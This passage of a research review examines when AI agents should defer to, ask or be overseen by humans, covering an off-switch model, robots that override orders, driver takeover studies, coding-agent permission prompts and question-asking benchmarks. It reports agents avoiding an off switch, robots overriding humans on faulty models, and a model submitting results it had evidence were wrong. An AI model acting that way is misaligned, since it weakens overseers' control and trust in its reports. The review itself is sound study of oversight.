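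If the agent could tell the human which type of code it had written, it could always defer to her, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal when the human knows everything useful that the agent knows, or when the agent can tell her all of it. Never deferring is optimal when these roles are reversed.

Between these extremes, the agent may ask a better-informed human less often. One variant has versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the best agent always asks, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the best agent asks about only one of the two types of code and averages 1.33, whereas always asking would average 1.17. The agent may also defer less often if it can send a short message before acting.

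These solutions rely on the human drawing the right conclusion from a request. Garber and colleagues find that if she ignores what a request implies, which may be more realistic, giving her more information can make the outcome worse. Their model covers a single decision with no penalty for asking, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that the payoffs may not capture everything she cares about, so an agent that maximizes them by avoiding the off switch may not be doing what she wants.

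### Following orders or inferring preferences

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a human who gives an order at every step and a robot that decides whether to follow it. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, θ · φ. The features φ might be the speed and cost of a delivery route, and the weights θ describe how much the human cares about each. She knows θ, but the robot has to infer it from her orders. She makes mistakes, ordering each action with a probability proportional to exp(value / β). When β is close to 0, she almost always orders the best action, and when β is very large, her orders are nearly random.

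The "autonomy advantage" is the average reward of the robot's actions minus the average reward of the human's orders. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. Suppose there are two actions, worth 1 and 0. At β = 1, the human orders the better one 73% of the time. A robot that has learned θ always takes the better one, so it follows 73% of her orders and has an advantage of 0.27. At β = 2, she orders the better one only 62% of the time, and the advantage is 0.38. A robot therefore gains more by acting on its own judgement when the human is less reliable, but it also learns θ more slowly from her orders.

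Milli and colleagues prove that, if a robot's model of the human is correct, the best robot that infers her preferences does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and does better unless she is perfectly rational. In their simulations, each step offered 10 random actions with 10 features each, and β, which sets how rational the human is, was 2. The robot estimated how much she valued each feature by finding the weights that made her past orders most likely. As it learned, it followed fewer orders, and its advantage over an obedient robot rose to the maximum possible.

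The robot was then given the wrong set of features. With extra, irrelevant features, it was more obedient than it should have been but still reached the maximum advantage. With features missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative, in which case the human would have been better off with a robot that simply obeyed.

For example, suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action the best, so a robot that infers preferences will never follow an order to take it. If the human wants the middle action because it is quieter, but the robot's model doesn't include how loud each action is, the robot will treat every order to take it as a mistake. Similarly, an agent whose features left out the coin would treat a fallback's jump towards the coin as a mistake.

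Milli and colleagues propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and for each one it works out whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. If the robot has the right features, the answer should nearly always be yes. If yes is clearly less common than that, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this check improved the results when features were missing and did no harm when none were.

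The check can miss small omissions, however. When ten randomly generated actions have nine features, each action is best under some set of weights, so a robot that lacked only one of the ten features would pass the check.

They advise aiming in the long term for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but erring towards obedience for now. Designers can do this by including too many features rather than too few, or by using the most likely weights, as in the simulations. The second method is at least as obedient to the human's first order as any other that infers preferences, and a wrong estimate of β doesn't change what the robot does. An obedient robot will carry out some of the human's mistakes, but it won't override her on the basis of a faulty model.

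### How quickly people take over

In these models the human responds immediately. Research on automated driving measures how long people take in practice. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the start of manual driving. Allowing too little time for the takeover reduces safety and comfort, but allowing too much can make drivers less alert.

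In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a driving-simulator experiment, 30 drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react to a request to take over. At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 94 metres in that time. Average times vary a good deal between experiments, according to SWOV's *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 129 studies.

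A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. A review of 51 studies by Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration and less steady lane-keeping, according to NRSO, a road-safety observatory in Athens. Urgent situations may partly explain this, since they call for both a quick response and a sharp manoeuvre.

If there is a delay in handing over, the agent has to request help before the problem arises, or stop and wait. An agent that takes ten actions per second would take about 31 steps in a 3.12-second delay. In a CoinRun level where the coin is in view for 20 steps, a request made as soon as the coin appears would come too late unless the game paused.

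Drivers can also be slow to react under partial automation, where the car steers and controls its speed but they are supposed to monitor the road. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes earlier research in which drivers braked 1.0 to 1.5 seconds later than in manual driving when the system failed to react to a braking car ahead. In another study, drivers took 1.27 seconds to correct the steering after a gust of wind, compared with 0.69 seconds when driving manually. But drivers who knew the system's limits and had experience with it could brake about as quickly as manual drivers.

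Attention may also decline over time. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* followed people using partial automation on real roads for several weeks. Their cars gave a warning when they took their eyes off the road or held the wheel too loosely. Among drivers who received at least one warning, warnings became more frequent over the weeks, which suggests that these drivers paid less attention as they became comfortable with the system. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the wider literature as mixed.

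If attention fades when nothing goes wrong, a good hand-off rule could make the human a worse fallback by rarely calling on them. *How Can I Trust You?* hypothesizes that drivers monitor more closely right after a failure, then gradually relax as the automation works reliably again. If so, a person would be least ready to take over after a long period without trouble. The findings above are only indirect evidence that rarer takeover requests slow people down, because they compare automated with manual driving, or later weeks with earlier ones, rather than rare requests with frequent ones.

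### A robot that learns when help is useful

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) describe a hand-off rule that accounts for how useful the human is. Their robot explores unfamiliar places such as tunnels while a remote operator supervises. When the robot gets stuck or covers the same ground again, the operator can place a waypoint on the map for it to head to. The team, from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, trained the rule to determine at each moment whether the robot should carry on or send an alert.

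The rule's inputs are the recent history of the robot's speed, movement and newly explored area, the time since the last alert, and maps of nearby obstacles. A neural network estimates the long-term value of carrying on and of sending an alert, and the rule picks the option with the higher value. During training, the same network also learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after human help. These predictions don't trigger alerts directly, but they encourage the network to represent information relevant to the choice.

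Training used records of 134 simulated exploration episodes. Jiang and colleagues added interventions from a model of human users, based on 27 participants in an earlier study, and cut the records into more than 99,000 sequences. The robot earns 1 point when the explored area grows and loses 1 when it doesn't. If an alert leads to an intervention and then to progress, the reward is

1 + 10 / (1 + exp(−increase in area)).

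This gives about 6 points for a tiny increase and nearly 11 for a large one. If the operator intervenes and no progress follows, the robot loses a point. If nobody responds, the robot loses a point when it then makes progress alone and gains one when it stays stuck.

The formula counts all progress after an intervention as the operator's, even progress the robot would have made alone. To check whether the help made a difference, Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 situations in simulation with and without an intervention. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0).

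The researchers compared the learned rule with three others in simulation. The threshold rule sends an alert if the robot moves less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or if the explored area doesn't grow for 10 seconds. The score rule sends an alert when the network predicts that the robot will make little progress alone and that help will be useful. LinUCB, a standard method for choosing between options, estimates the immediate reward of each choice and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Simulated experts and novices responded to alerts immediately, with 50 runs for each group.

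| Rule | Area explored, expert help (m²) | Area explored, novice help (m²) | Recovery time, expert (s) | Recovery time, novice (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 199.0 | 189.7 | 70.5 | 100.6 |
| Score | 218.6 | 205.4 | 43.8 | 63.5 |
| LinUCB | 224.3 | 205.8 | 38.7 | 56.7 |
| Learned rule | 232.0 | 217.0 | 29.1 | 41.2 |

Dividing the area explored by the progress per alert suggests that the threshold rule sent about 24 alerts per run with expert help and about 40 with novice help. Poor help may leave the robot in trouble, which soon sets off another alert. By the same estimate, the learned rule sent only about 11 alerts with experts and 13 with novices. Without its two extra predictions, the learned rule explored less than LinUCB with either group, so those predictions accounted for much of its success.

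The test with real users compared the learned rule with the threshold rule and no alerts. Twenty people, most of them novices, supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors in three ten-minute sessions, one for each condition, in random order. They also had to check objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch it all the time.

| Average per session | No alerts | Threshold rule | Learned rule |
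|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Recovery time (s) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored 14% more with the learned rule than with the threshold rule, with 37% fewer alerts. Participants also reported a lower workload. The differences in recovery time and trust were not statistically significant, and participants rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful.

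Based on these averages, each session had roughly eight successful and nine unsuccessful alerts under the threshold rule, compared with roughly seven successful and four unsuccessful under the learned rule. The benefit therefore seems to have come from avoiding useless alerts and timing the others better, rather than from getting more help.

This study also comes closest to testing whether people respond more slowly when requests are rarer. Recovery time, which includes the operator's response time, did not increase when there were fewer alerts. But the learned rule also changed when alerts were sent, and it still sent about one a minute, so the result reveals little about an operator who gets one alert a day. The evidence that the learned rule beats the score rule and LinUCB comes only from simulation, because neither of those two was tested with real users.

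### People who judge better than they act

Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, address poor human control during training. Their method, AGSA, assumes that people can compare two attempts more reliably than they can perform the task. A separate program, the gating agent, decides when to call the human. She says whether the situation was worth her attention, takes control for a few steps, and then says whether this intervention went better than her previous one. The gating agent uses these judgements to learn when calling her is worthwhile in the long run.

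The agent doing the task never copies the human's actions. It receives −1 for an action that comes just before an intervention and 0 for its other actions, so it learns to avoid situations that require help. The human's clumsy steering can still affect where the agent resumes.

Xue and colleagues tested this with simulated bodies that learn to move. The fallbacks were programs that performed at about 20%, 50% and 100% of the best performance. The table compares AGSA with DAgger, an older method that trains the agent to imitate its fallback. A score of 100 is expert performance, and all scores are for the trained agent acting alone.

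| Task and method | Fallback at 20% | Fallback at 50% | Fallback at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, imitation | 20 | 39 | 71 |
| Hopper, AGSA | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Walker2d, imitation | 12 | 20 | 58 |
| Walker2d, AGSA | 114 | 109 | 129 |
| HalfCheetah, imitation | 18 | 32 | 53 |
| HalfCheetah, AGSA | 83 | 89 | 90 |

The fallback's skill made much less difference with AGSA. However, the simulated judgements came from the tasks' true rewards and learned estimates of long-term value, so even the weak fallback, which was bad at moving, was in effect a good judge of movement. A real novice may be bad at both.

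In a second experiment, students who knew little or nothing about a driving simulator used a keyboard to supervise a car learning to drive in it, with random delays added. After training with AGSA, the car completed 40% of test drives alone, against 19% for the next best method. The students took part in about 40% of the training steps, compared with all of the steps under methods that rely on constant monitoring. They also reported less concentration and anxiety with AGSA.

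Lengthening each intervention from 4 steps to 10 also reduced the average Hopper score from 94 to 31. Longer interventions mean fewer switches, but here they made training worse, even with the most skilled fallback.

AGSA uses people only during training, so a car that fails 60% of its test drives has no human to hand over to. Jiang's rule is designed for deployment, where the operator can respond late or not at all.

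### The best help rate for a given person

Skill, delay and attention can all enter one simple condition. Suppose that, if the agent keeps control on a step, it makes a serious mistake with probability r, which loses L units of reward. The human would make such a mistake with probability e, and she responds in time with probability a. Otherwise, the agent's action goes ahead. A request incurs the query cost c either way. It is worthwhile when a · (r − e) · L > c, or

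r > e + c / (a · L).

Dividing by *a* has the same effect as dividing by the chance that an override succeeds. The table uses *L* = 10 and *c* = 0.5, with *r* equal to 0 on 80% of steps, 0.12 on 10%, 0.2 on 6% and 0.5 on 4%.

| Human's error rate, e | Responds in time, a | Ask when r is above | Best help rate | Net gain per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0.10 | 20% | 24 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.15 | 10% | 8.5 |
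| 20% | 100% | 0.25 | 4% | 10 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.55 | 0% | 0 |

The best help rate falls as the human becomes less skilled or less likely to respond in time. This rate counts every step with a request, including those where the human responds too late. An excellent driver who usually responds too late is no use to this agent, and she would get requests she could do nothing about.

For a slow but skilled person, asking earlier may work better than asking less often. If a longer warning raised a from 50% to 100%, the best help rate would double, from 10% to 20%. Earlier requests require predicting further ahead, so more of them will be unnecessary.

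Applying the condition also requires an estimate of r, and an agent that relies on a proxy feature may estimate that r is near zero just when it needs help.

An operator's attention may depend on how often the agent asks, although the table holds it fixed. Suppose a skilled operator's attention, *a*, falls from 100% to 50% because the agent seldom calls her. Under the condition, the agent should then ask less often, which may reduce her attention further. If *a* reaches 10%, the agent stops asking altogether, even though regular requests might have kept her attentive and produced a large gain.

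In *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) propose adding the "interaction context" to the state that the agent plans with. This includes who has the initiative, how the other party is likely to respond, and whether the task is going normally or recovering from a problem. When the human's engagement is declining, the agent may delay an action, ask for confirmation or go ahead alone, depending on how each choice affects both the task and the human's later engagement.

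Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent will soon need the human to prevent a loss of 10. If asking her for confirmation now would raise her chance of responding in time from 50% to 90%, the request reduces the expected loss by 0.1 · 0.4 · 10 = 0.4. If interrupting her counts as a loss of 0.3, the agent should ask even if it is certain to act correctly on the present step. If she is already overloaded and the request would lower her chance of responding, it would increase the expected loss, which is a reason to leave her alone.

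Shekhar and colleagues present a conceptual framework and do not measure how engagement changes, so a designer would have to measure it for the people and task in question. Participants in the study by Jiang and colleagues said alerts were most useful as reminders when they were busy with their other task. It remains to be tested whether an occasional unnecessary alert would keep people ready for an important one or teach them to ignore it.

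## Language-model agents that ask, and users who approve or interrupt

When an agent writes code or uses software tools, the person supervising it usually answers a question, grants or refuses permission, or interrupts to correct a mistake, and the agent then continues. She seldom performs the next step herself. Her answer stays in the text the agent works from, so it can affect every later step. If an agent takes 200 steps and asks one question, its help rate is only 0.5%, but the answer may determine whether the other 199 steps are useful.

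Asking for permission gets the agent more limited help than asking a question, because the person can stop a harmful action but doesn't give the agent information it lacks. The test for handing over still applies to both, so a question or permission prompt should improve the expected result enough to justify the burden on the person. Whether it does depends on the agent noticing what it doesn't know, in the case of a question, or on the person reading a permission prompt carefully enough to refuse the wrong action.

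### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default needs approval for each action. The study measures the length of "turns", which begin when the agent starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

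People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that they had changed how they supervised. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, but someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong.

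This explanation is plausible, but the figures compare different people. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised differently from the start. The interruption rate also depends on how long turns last. If experienced users' turns were twice as long, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per minute than interrupting 5% of the shorter turns.

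The agent also stopped to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In some of those cases, the agent may have failed to ask a question it should have asked.

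Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent, the product and the staff's experience could all have changed in that time, so the figures don't show that intervening less improved the results.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It argues, among other things, that capability can't fully explain why the longest turns grew, because they grew steadily and didn't jump when new models came out. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. But a long turn is not necessarily a successful one. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success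 rate. Those five hours are how long a person would need, while the 45 minutes are how long the agent ran, so the difference doesn't measure unused autonomy.

The study can't show whether users interrupted, or the agent asked, at the right moments. That would require knowing what would have happened if the user had not interrupted, or if the agent had guessed instead of asking. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The data come from one company, the full sessions come from one product used mostly for programming, and Claude itself classified the sessions. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not check those classifications by hand against the underlying data.

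Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them, but the true share is probably lower because Claude sometimes detected a human where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, so a rule for irreversible mistakes has to pick out about eight actions in every thousand.

### Permission prompts and automatic checks

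Asking the user to approve every action protects her only if she notices the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a test with 1,053 paid developers. Partway through each session, the organizers replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of the developers (13.6%) refused it.

Anthropic compared the developers with "auto mode", in which a separate classifier evaluates each action and blocks those that look harmful (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the developers approved. The developers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed, so having both check every command would have caught 943, barely more than auto mode alone.

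The developers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands were not harder to recognize. Research on driving suggests that people lose attention when they rarely have to act, but the developers seem to have lost it because the system prompted them constantly and nearly every request was harmless.

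These results are strong evidence against approving each command by hand, but weaker evidence about how well auto mode protects people in practice. The test used planted commands, and the developers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Catch rates must also be weighed against false alarms, because a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that automatic checks are better than constant prompts, but wants more independent confirmation and points out that 11% of the harmful actions still got through.

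Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, drawing on sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates depend on how many sessions the systems flagged in each mode. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 100 with manual approval and 300 in auto mode, the same percentages would mean about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode. Users also choose their mode, and may choose differently for risky tasks.

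On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans. A program took over routine permission decisions, while people set limits in advance and interrupt when they see a problem.

### When agent and human both choose

A permission prompt works only if the agent asks and the human pays attention. *The Oversight Game* models both choices. At each step, a fixed, pretrained agent proposes an action. A control layer then chooses whether to "play" the action or "ask", while the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". If the layer asks and the human oversees, she can replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead. She therefore has less power than a Claude Code user, who can interrupt at any time.

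The main theorem gives a condition under which more autonomy can't harm her. Suppose each party's expected total reward splits into a shared part Φ and a private part U:

V_agent = Φ(both policies) + U_agent(human's policy)

V_human = Φ(both policies) + U_human(agent's policy).

A game whose rewards split this way is called a Markov potential game. The agent's private part depends only on the human's policy, so it doesn't change when the agent switches from asking to playing in one state. Any gain to the agent must come from Φ, which the human shares. The human's private part could still fall, so the theorem also assumes that being asked less often never lowers it (the "ask-burden" assumption). In a Markov potential game where this assumption holds, a switch that leaves the agent no worse off also leaves the human no worse off.

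For example, if playing instead of asking raises the agent's value by 2, then Φ rises by 2. If the human also saves 0.5 by not handling a request, she gains 2.5. But suppose instead that requests are worth 3 to her overall because they tell her what the agent is doing. Then she is worse off by 1 when the agent plays without asking, and the theorem doesn't apply.

These conditions are demanding. The simplest way to satisfy both is to give the agent and the human exactly the same reward, but that makes the theorem nearly trivial, because whatever benefits one then benefits the other by definition. *The Oversight Game* presents the conditions as a specification for designers and proves weaker results for cases that come close. If each party's reward on a step differs from a shared reward by at most κ, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the human's value by at most 4κ / (1 − γ), where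 γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1, the limit is 40. In the paper's gridworld, the penalty is 0.1 for asking and 50 for entering lava, so even a small difference in rewards could permit a large loss.

The theorem also concerns an action's true value, not the agent's estimate of it, so an agent that relies on a proxy feature may play when asking would have been better for both parties. The shared reward in the experiments covers only harms that the designer has listed, as do the driving constraints described earlier.

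Sharing a reward doesn't guarantee that the agent and the user will coordinate, either. The table shows their common reward in a state where the agent's proposed action leads into lava. The penalty is 50 for the lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome is for the agent to ask and the human to oversee. The combination of play and trust is disastrous, but neither party can improve on it by changing alone, because asking a human who always trusts, or overseeing an agent that always plays, only adds a cost. The paper proves that if any completely safe arrangement exists, there is one with the least possible oversight in which neither party can reduce its cost alone without giving up safety. The proof doesn't guarantee that learning will always find this arrangement.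 In this example, though, the bad combination is fragile, because the agent gains by asking as soon as the human oversees more than one time in 500.

### Lava and smart locks

In the gridworld, an agent learned to cross a 10-by-12 map along dirt paths. The experimenters then put lava in three places on its route. The agent's own policy stayed fixed, but the control layer learned when to ask and a simulated human learned when to oversee. The human knew which moves were immediately dangerous but not where the goal was, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random.

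The share of violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the agent still reached its goal. Both parties intervened on about half of the steps at first and on 28.2% by the end. A fallback that is worse at the task can therefore be useful if it recognizes danger. However, the two learned by running into simulated lava on the same map they were tested on, so the result, like that of an oracle rule, shows only what is achievable.

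The other experiment used 144 scenarios about software tools, adapted from the ToolEmu benchmark. In one, a user wants to give guests access to a smart lock but leaves it unclear who the guests are and how long access should last. Each scenario became a diagram of 7 to 10 states, typically with two or three decision points. Two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the human. Each read a description of the current state and answered with one word. The two copies were trained separately on the shared reward.

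On 30 scenarios kept out of training, the average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4 over ten training runs. The agent asked in 99.4% of the risky states and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% and 2.7%, so the pair had clearly learned to tell the two kinds of state apart. But the designers had already decided which states were risky and written a description of each state, and the agent didn't have to discover partway through a task that something was missing. No person took part, and when both parties intervened at a risky state, the rules ensured a safe result.

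According to the conference summary of *The Oversight Game*, a practical reason to limit requests is that an agent that asks too often will stop getting useful answers. The drop from 17% to 5% in the test of permission prompts supports this concern. The game accounts for the concern only indirectly, through a fixed penalty for each request, and its human gives equally good corrections however often the agent asks.

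### Tasks that cannot be finished without asking

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice missing information while they work. The researchers used 300 tasks from existing benchmarks, half of them repairs to large software projects and half requests for data from a database. They hid or changed information in each task to create three to five obstacles, which they call "blockers".

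About 42% of the obstacles are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one about "countries in the Middle East", since people may disagree about which countries count. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south. Reviewers rejected any obstacle that an agent could resolve by searching the files, answering one of the other questions or guessing, including guessing a common default setting.

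Two checks confirmed that the obstacles mattered. Models could solve no more than 5% of the tasks without a way to ask, and at least one model had to solve close to 90% when given all the missing information. Agents discover most obstacles only while working on the task. When Claude Opus 4.6 could see a database request but not explore the database, the share of obstacles it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

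The agent asks questions through a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. Another language model compares each question with the list of obstacles. If the question targets one of them, the model returns the missing information; otherwise, it replies that the question is irrelevant. According to *Hil-bench (human-in-loop Benchmark)*, the instructions tell the agent that this colleague is available and that it should ask when it can't resolve something itself, so a failure to ask can't be due to the agent being unaware of the option.

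The table shows the results in percent. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. Recall, precision and their harmonic mean, Ask-F1, are as defined earlier. The comparison with full information covers four of the models.

| Task and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it has to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86 | 5 | 14 | 55 | 22 |
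| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86 | 17 | 23 | 54 | 32 |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89 | 35 | 59 | 36 | 44 |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91 | 39 | 61 | 54 | 57 |
| Database, GPT-5.5 | – | 27 | 52 | 69 | 59 |
| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67 | 2 | 24 | 57 | 33 |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67 | 1 | 27 | 52 | 36 |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 | 5 | 36 | 48 | 41 |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69 | 9 | 35 | 26 | 30 |
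| Software, GPT-5.5 | – | 32 | 55 | 43 | 48 |

Every model with both figures solved far fewer tasks when it had to work out what to ask. Trinh and colleagues conclude that judgement about when to ask is the limiting factor. The drop is so large partly because an agent has to resolve every obstacle in a task, so it can find most obstacles and still fail most tasks. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four obstacles, independently of the others, finds all four in about 14% of attempts. With three attempts, its chance of at least one success is about 36%, close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved on database tasks.

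GPT-5.5 solved 32% of the software tasks, more than three times as many as Claude Opus 4.6, so this ability may be improving quickly. The results predate newer models such as Claude Opus 5. Getting an answer is only useful if the agent then does the rest of the work correctly. On database tasks, GPT-5.5 asked slightly better questions than Claude Opus 4.6, as measured by Ask-F1, but solved fewer tasks.

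Ask-F1 discourages agents from asking about everything. An agent that finds four of five obstacles by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, which gives a score of 14.5%. But the score treats a missed obstacle and a wasted question alike, although their consequences differ. Suppose one agent has a recall of 90% and a precision of 40%, and another has these figures reversed. Both score 55%. On a task with four obstacles, the first agent asks about nine questions and finds all four obstacles 66% of the time. The second asks about two questions and finds them all less than 3% of the time. Most users would accept seven extra questions for a much better chance of finding every obstacle, unless each question was very burdensome.

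### Not noticing and not asking

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly failed by acting on false assumptions without detecting that they lacked information. When a task asked for "mentorship" badges, for example, GPT-5.4 dropped the qualifier and searched for badges of any kind. This search is harmless, so a classifier that screens for harmful commands should let it through. The model works competently towards the wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin.

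Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that something was wrong. A separate analysis covered database failures in which a model pursued the wrong objective or made up information. In 9 of 20 such cases, Claude submitted its result despite having explicit evidence that it was wrong. This was partly a product of the test, because the agent had no way to ask in those attempts. But when it could ask, it still submitted a result despite such evidence in 8 of 20 cases.

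These two problems probably need different remedies. When Claude writes in its reasoning that it is stuck, a hand-off rule that monitors the reasoning could make it ask the user. The same rule would do little for a model that shows no sign of doubt. The comparison between models is uncertain, though, because there were few cases and a model classified them.

### Training an agent to ask

The team also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted an obstacle and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of a task, it received an additional reward equal to the share of obstacles it had asked about. For example, if it asked three questions that targeted three of four obstacles and three that were irrelevant or repeated, its total reward was 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.35.

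This reward implicitly sets how likely a question must be to reveal a new obstacle before it is worth asking. On a task with four obstacles, finding a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward, and a wasted question subtracts 0.1. The agent therefore gains on average by asking whenever the chance of finding a new obstacle is above 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. A designer who thought users were less patient could raise the penalty. With a penalty of 0.55, the chance would have to be above 50%.

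The model trained on 120 tasks of one type and was tested on 30 new tasks of each type. Recall, precision and the share of tasks solved all improved on new tasks of the type it had trained on. The reward didn't depend on whether the model solved the task, so the higher success rate suggests that better questions led to better work. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions on software tasks, and vice versa, but by less than training on the same type did.

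Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, calls this transfer its most important finding and says the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than learning rules for one type of task. That may be true, but the two types share the same tool for asking, the same three kinds of obstacle and the same simulated colleague. Every task also contains at least three obstacles, so a model could improve just by learning to expect a few gaps and keep looking until it finds them. If a specification were complete, that habit would produce only unnecessary questions. A test that mixed tasks with complete and incomplete specifications would show whether the model had learned when not to ask.

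### Training an agent to do without help

An agent can also ask for help during training so that it can work alone later. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *EAPO*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. While working on a problem, it could consult up to three copies of a stronger model with 32 billion parameters. It received a reward for a correct final answer, and learned from this both how to reason and when to consult the stronger model.

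The training gradually withdraws this help. At training step s, the model sees each expert reply with probability 1/s, and otherwise has to continue as if the expert had not answered. It sees every reply at the first step, 10% of them at the tenth and 1% at the hundredth. The number of turns it may take on each problem also shrinks. If the model asked equally often throughout the first 100 steps, it would see only about as many replies as in five steps of unrestricted help, more than half of them in the first ten steps.

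The model then attempted three sets of competition problems without help. The scores are averages over the three sets, with 32 attempts at each problem.

| Method | Average score | Expert available in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.5 | No |
| Original model consulting the experts | 49.4 | Yes |
| Trained to imitate the experts, better of two versions | 43.2 | No |
| Trained without experts | 59.2 | No |
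| EAPO | 64.1 | No |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, which raised the score by 16.6 points. Temporary access to experts added another 4.9 points. The quality of the help mattered, since the score was 61.6 with a smaller expert of 14 billion parameters. The trained model also did much better alone than the original model did with access to experts.

EAPO withdraws expert help on a fixed schedule, so a model that learns slowly loses it as quickly as one that learns fast. The method of Affinita and colleagues instead reduces the fallback's share as the agent catches up. Song and colleagues report that the model came to consult the experts mainly on difficult problems, but the test doesn't measure this because the model can no longer ask them for help.

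Withdrawing help makes sense for mathematics because the model can learn to find the answers itself, but an agent can't learn through practice what a particular user means by a "quick" pit stop. An agent trained on EAPO's schedule would also learn that most of its questions get no reply, and it might then guess even when only the user knows the answer.
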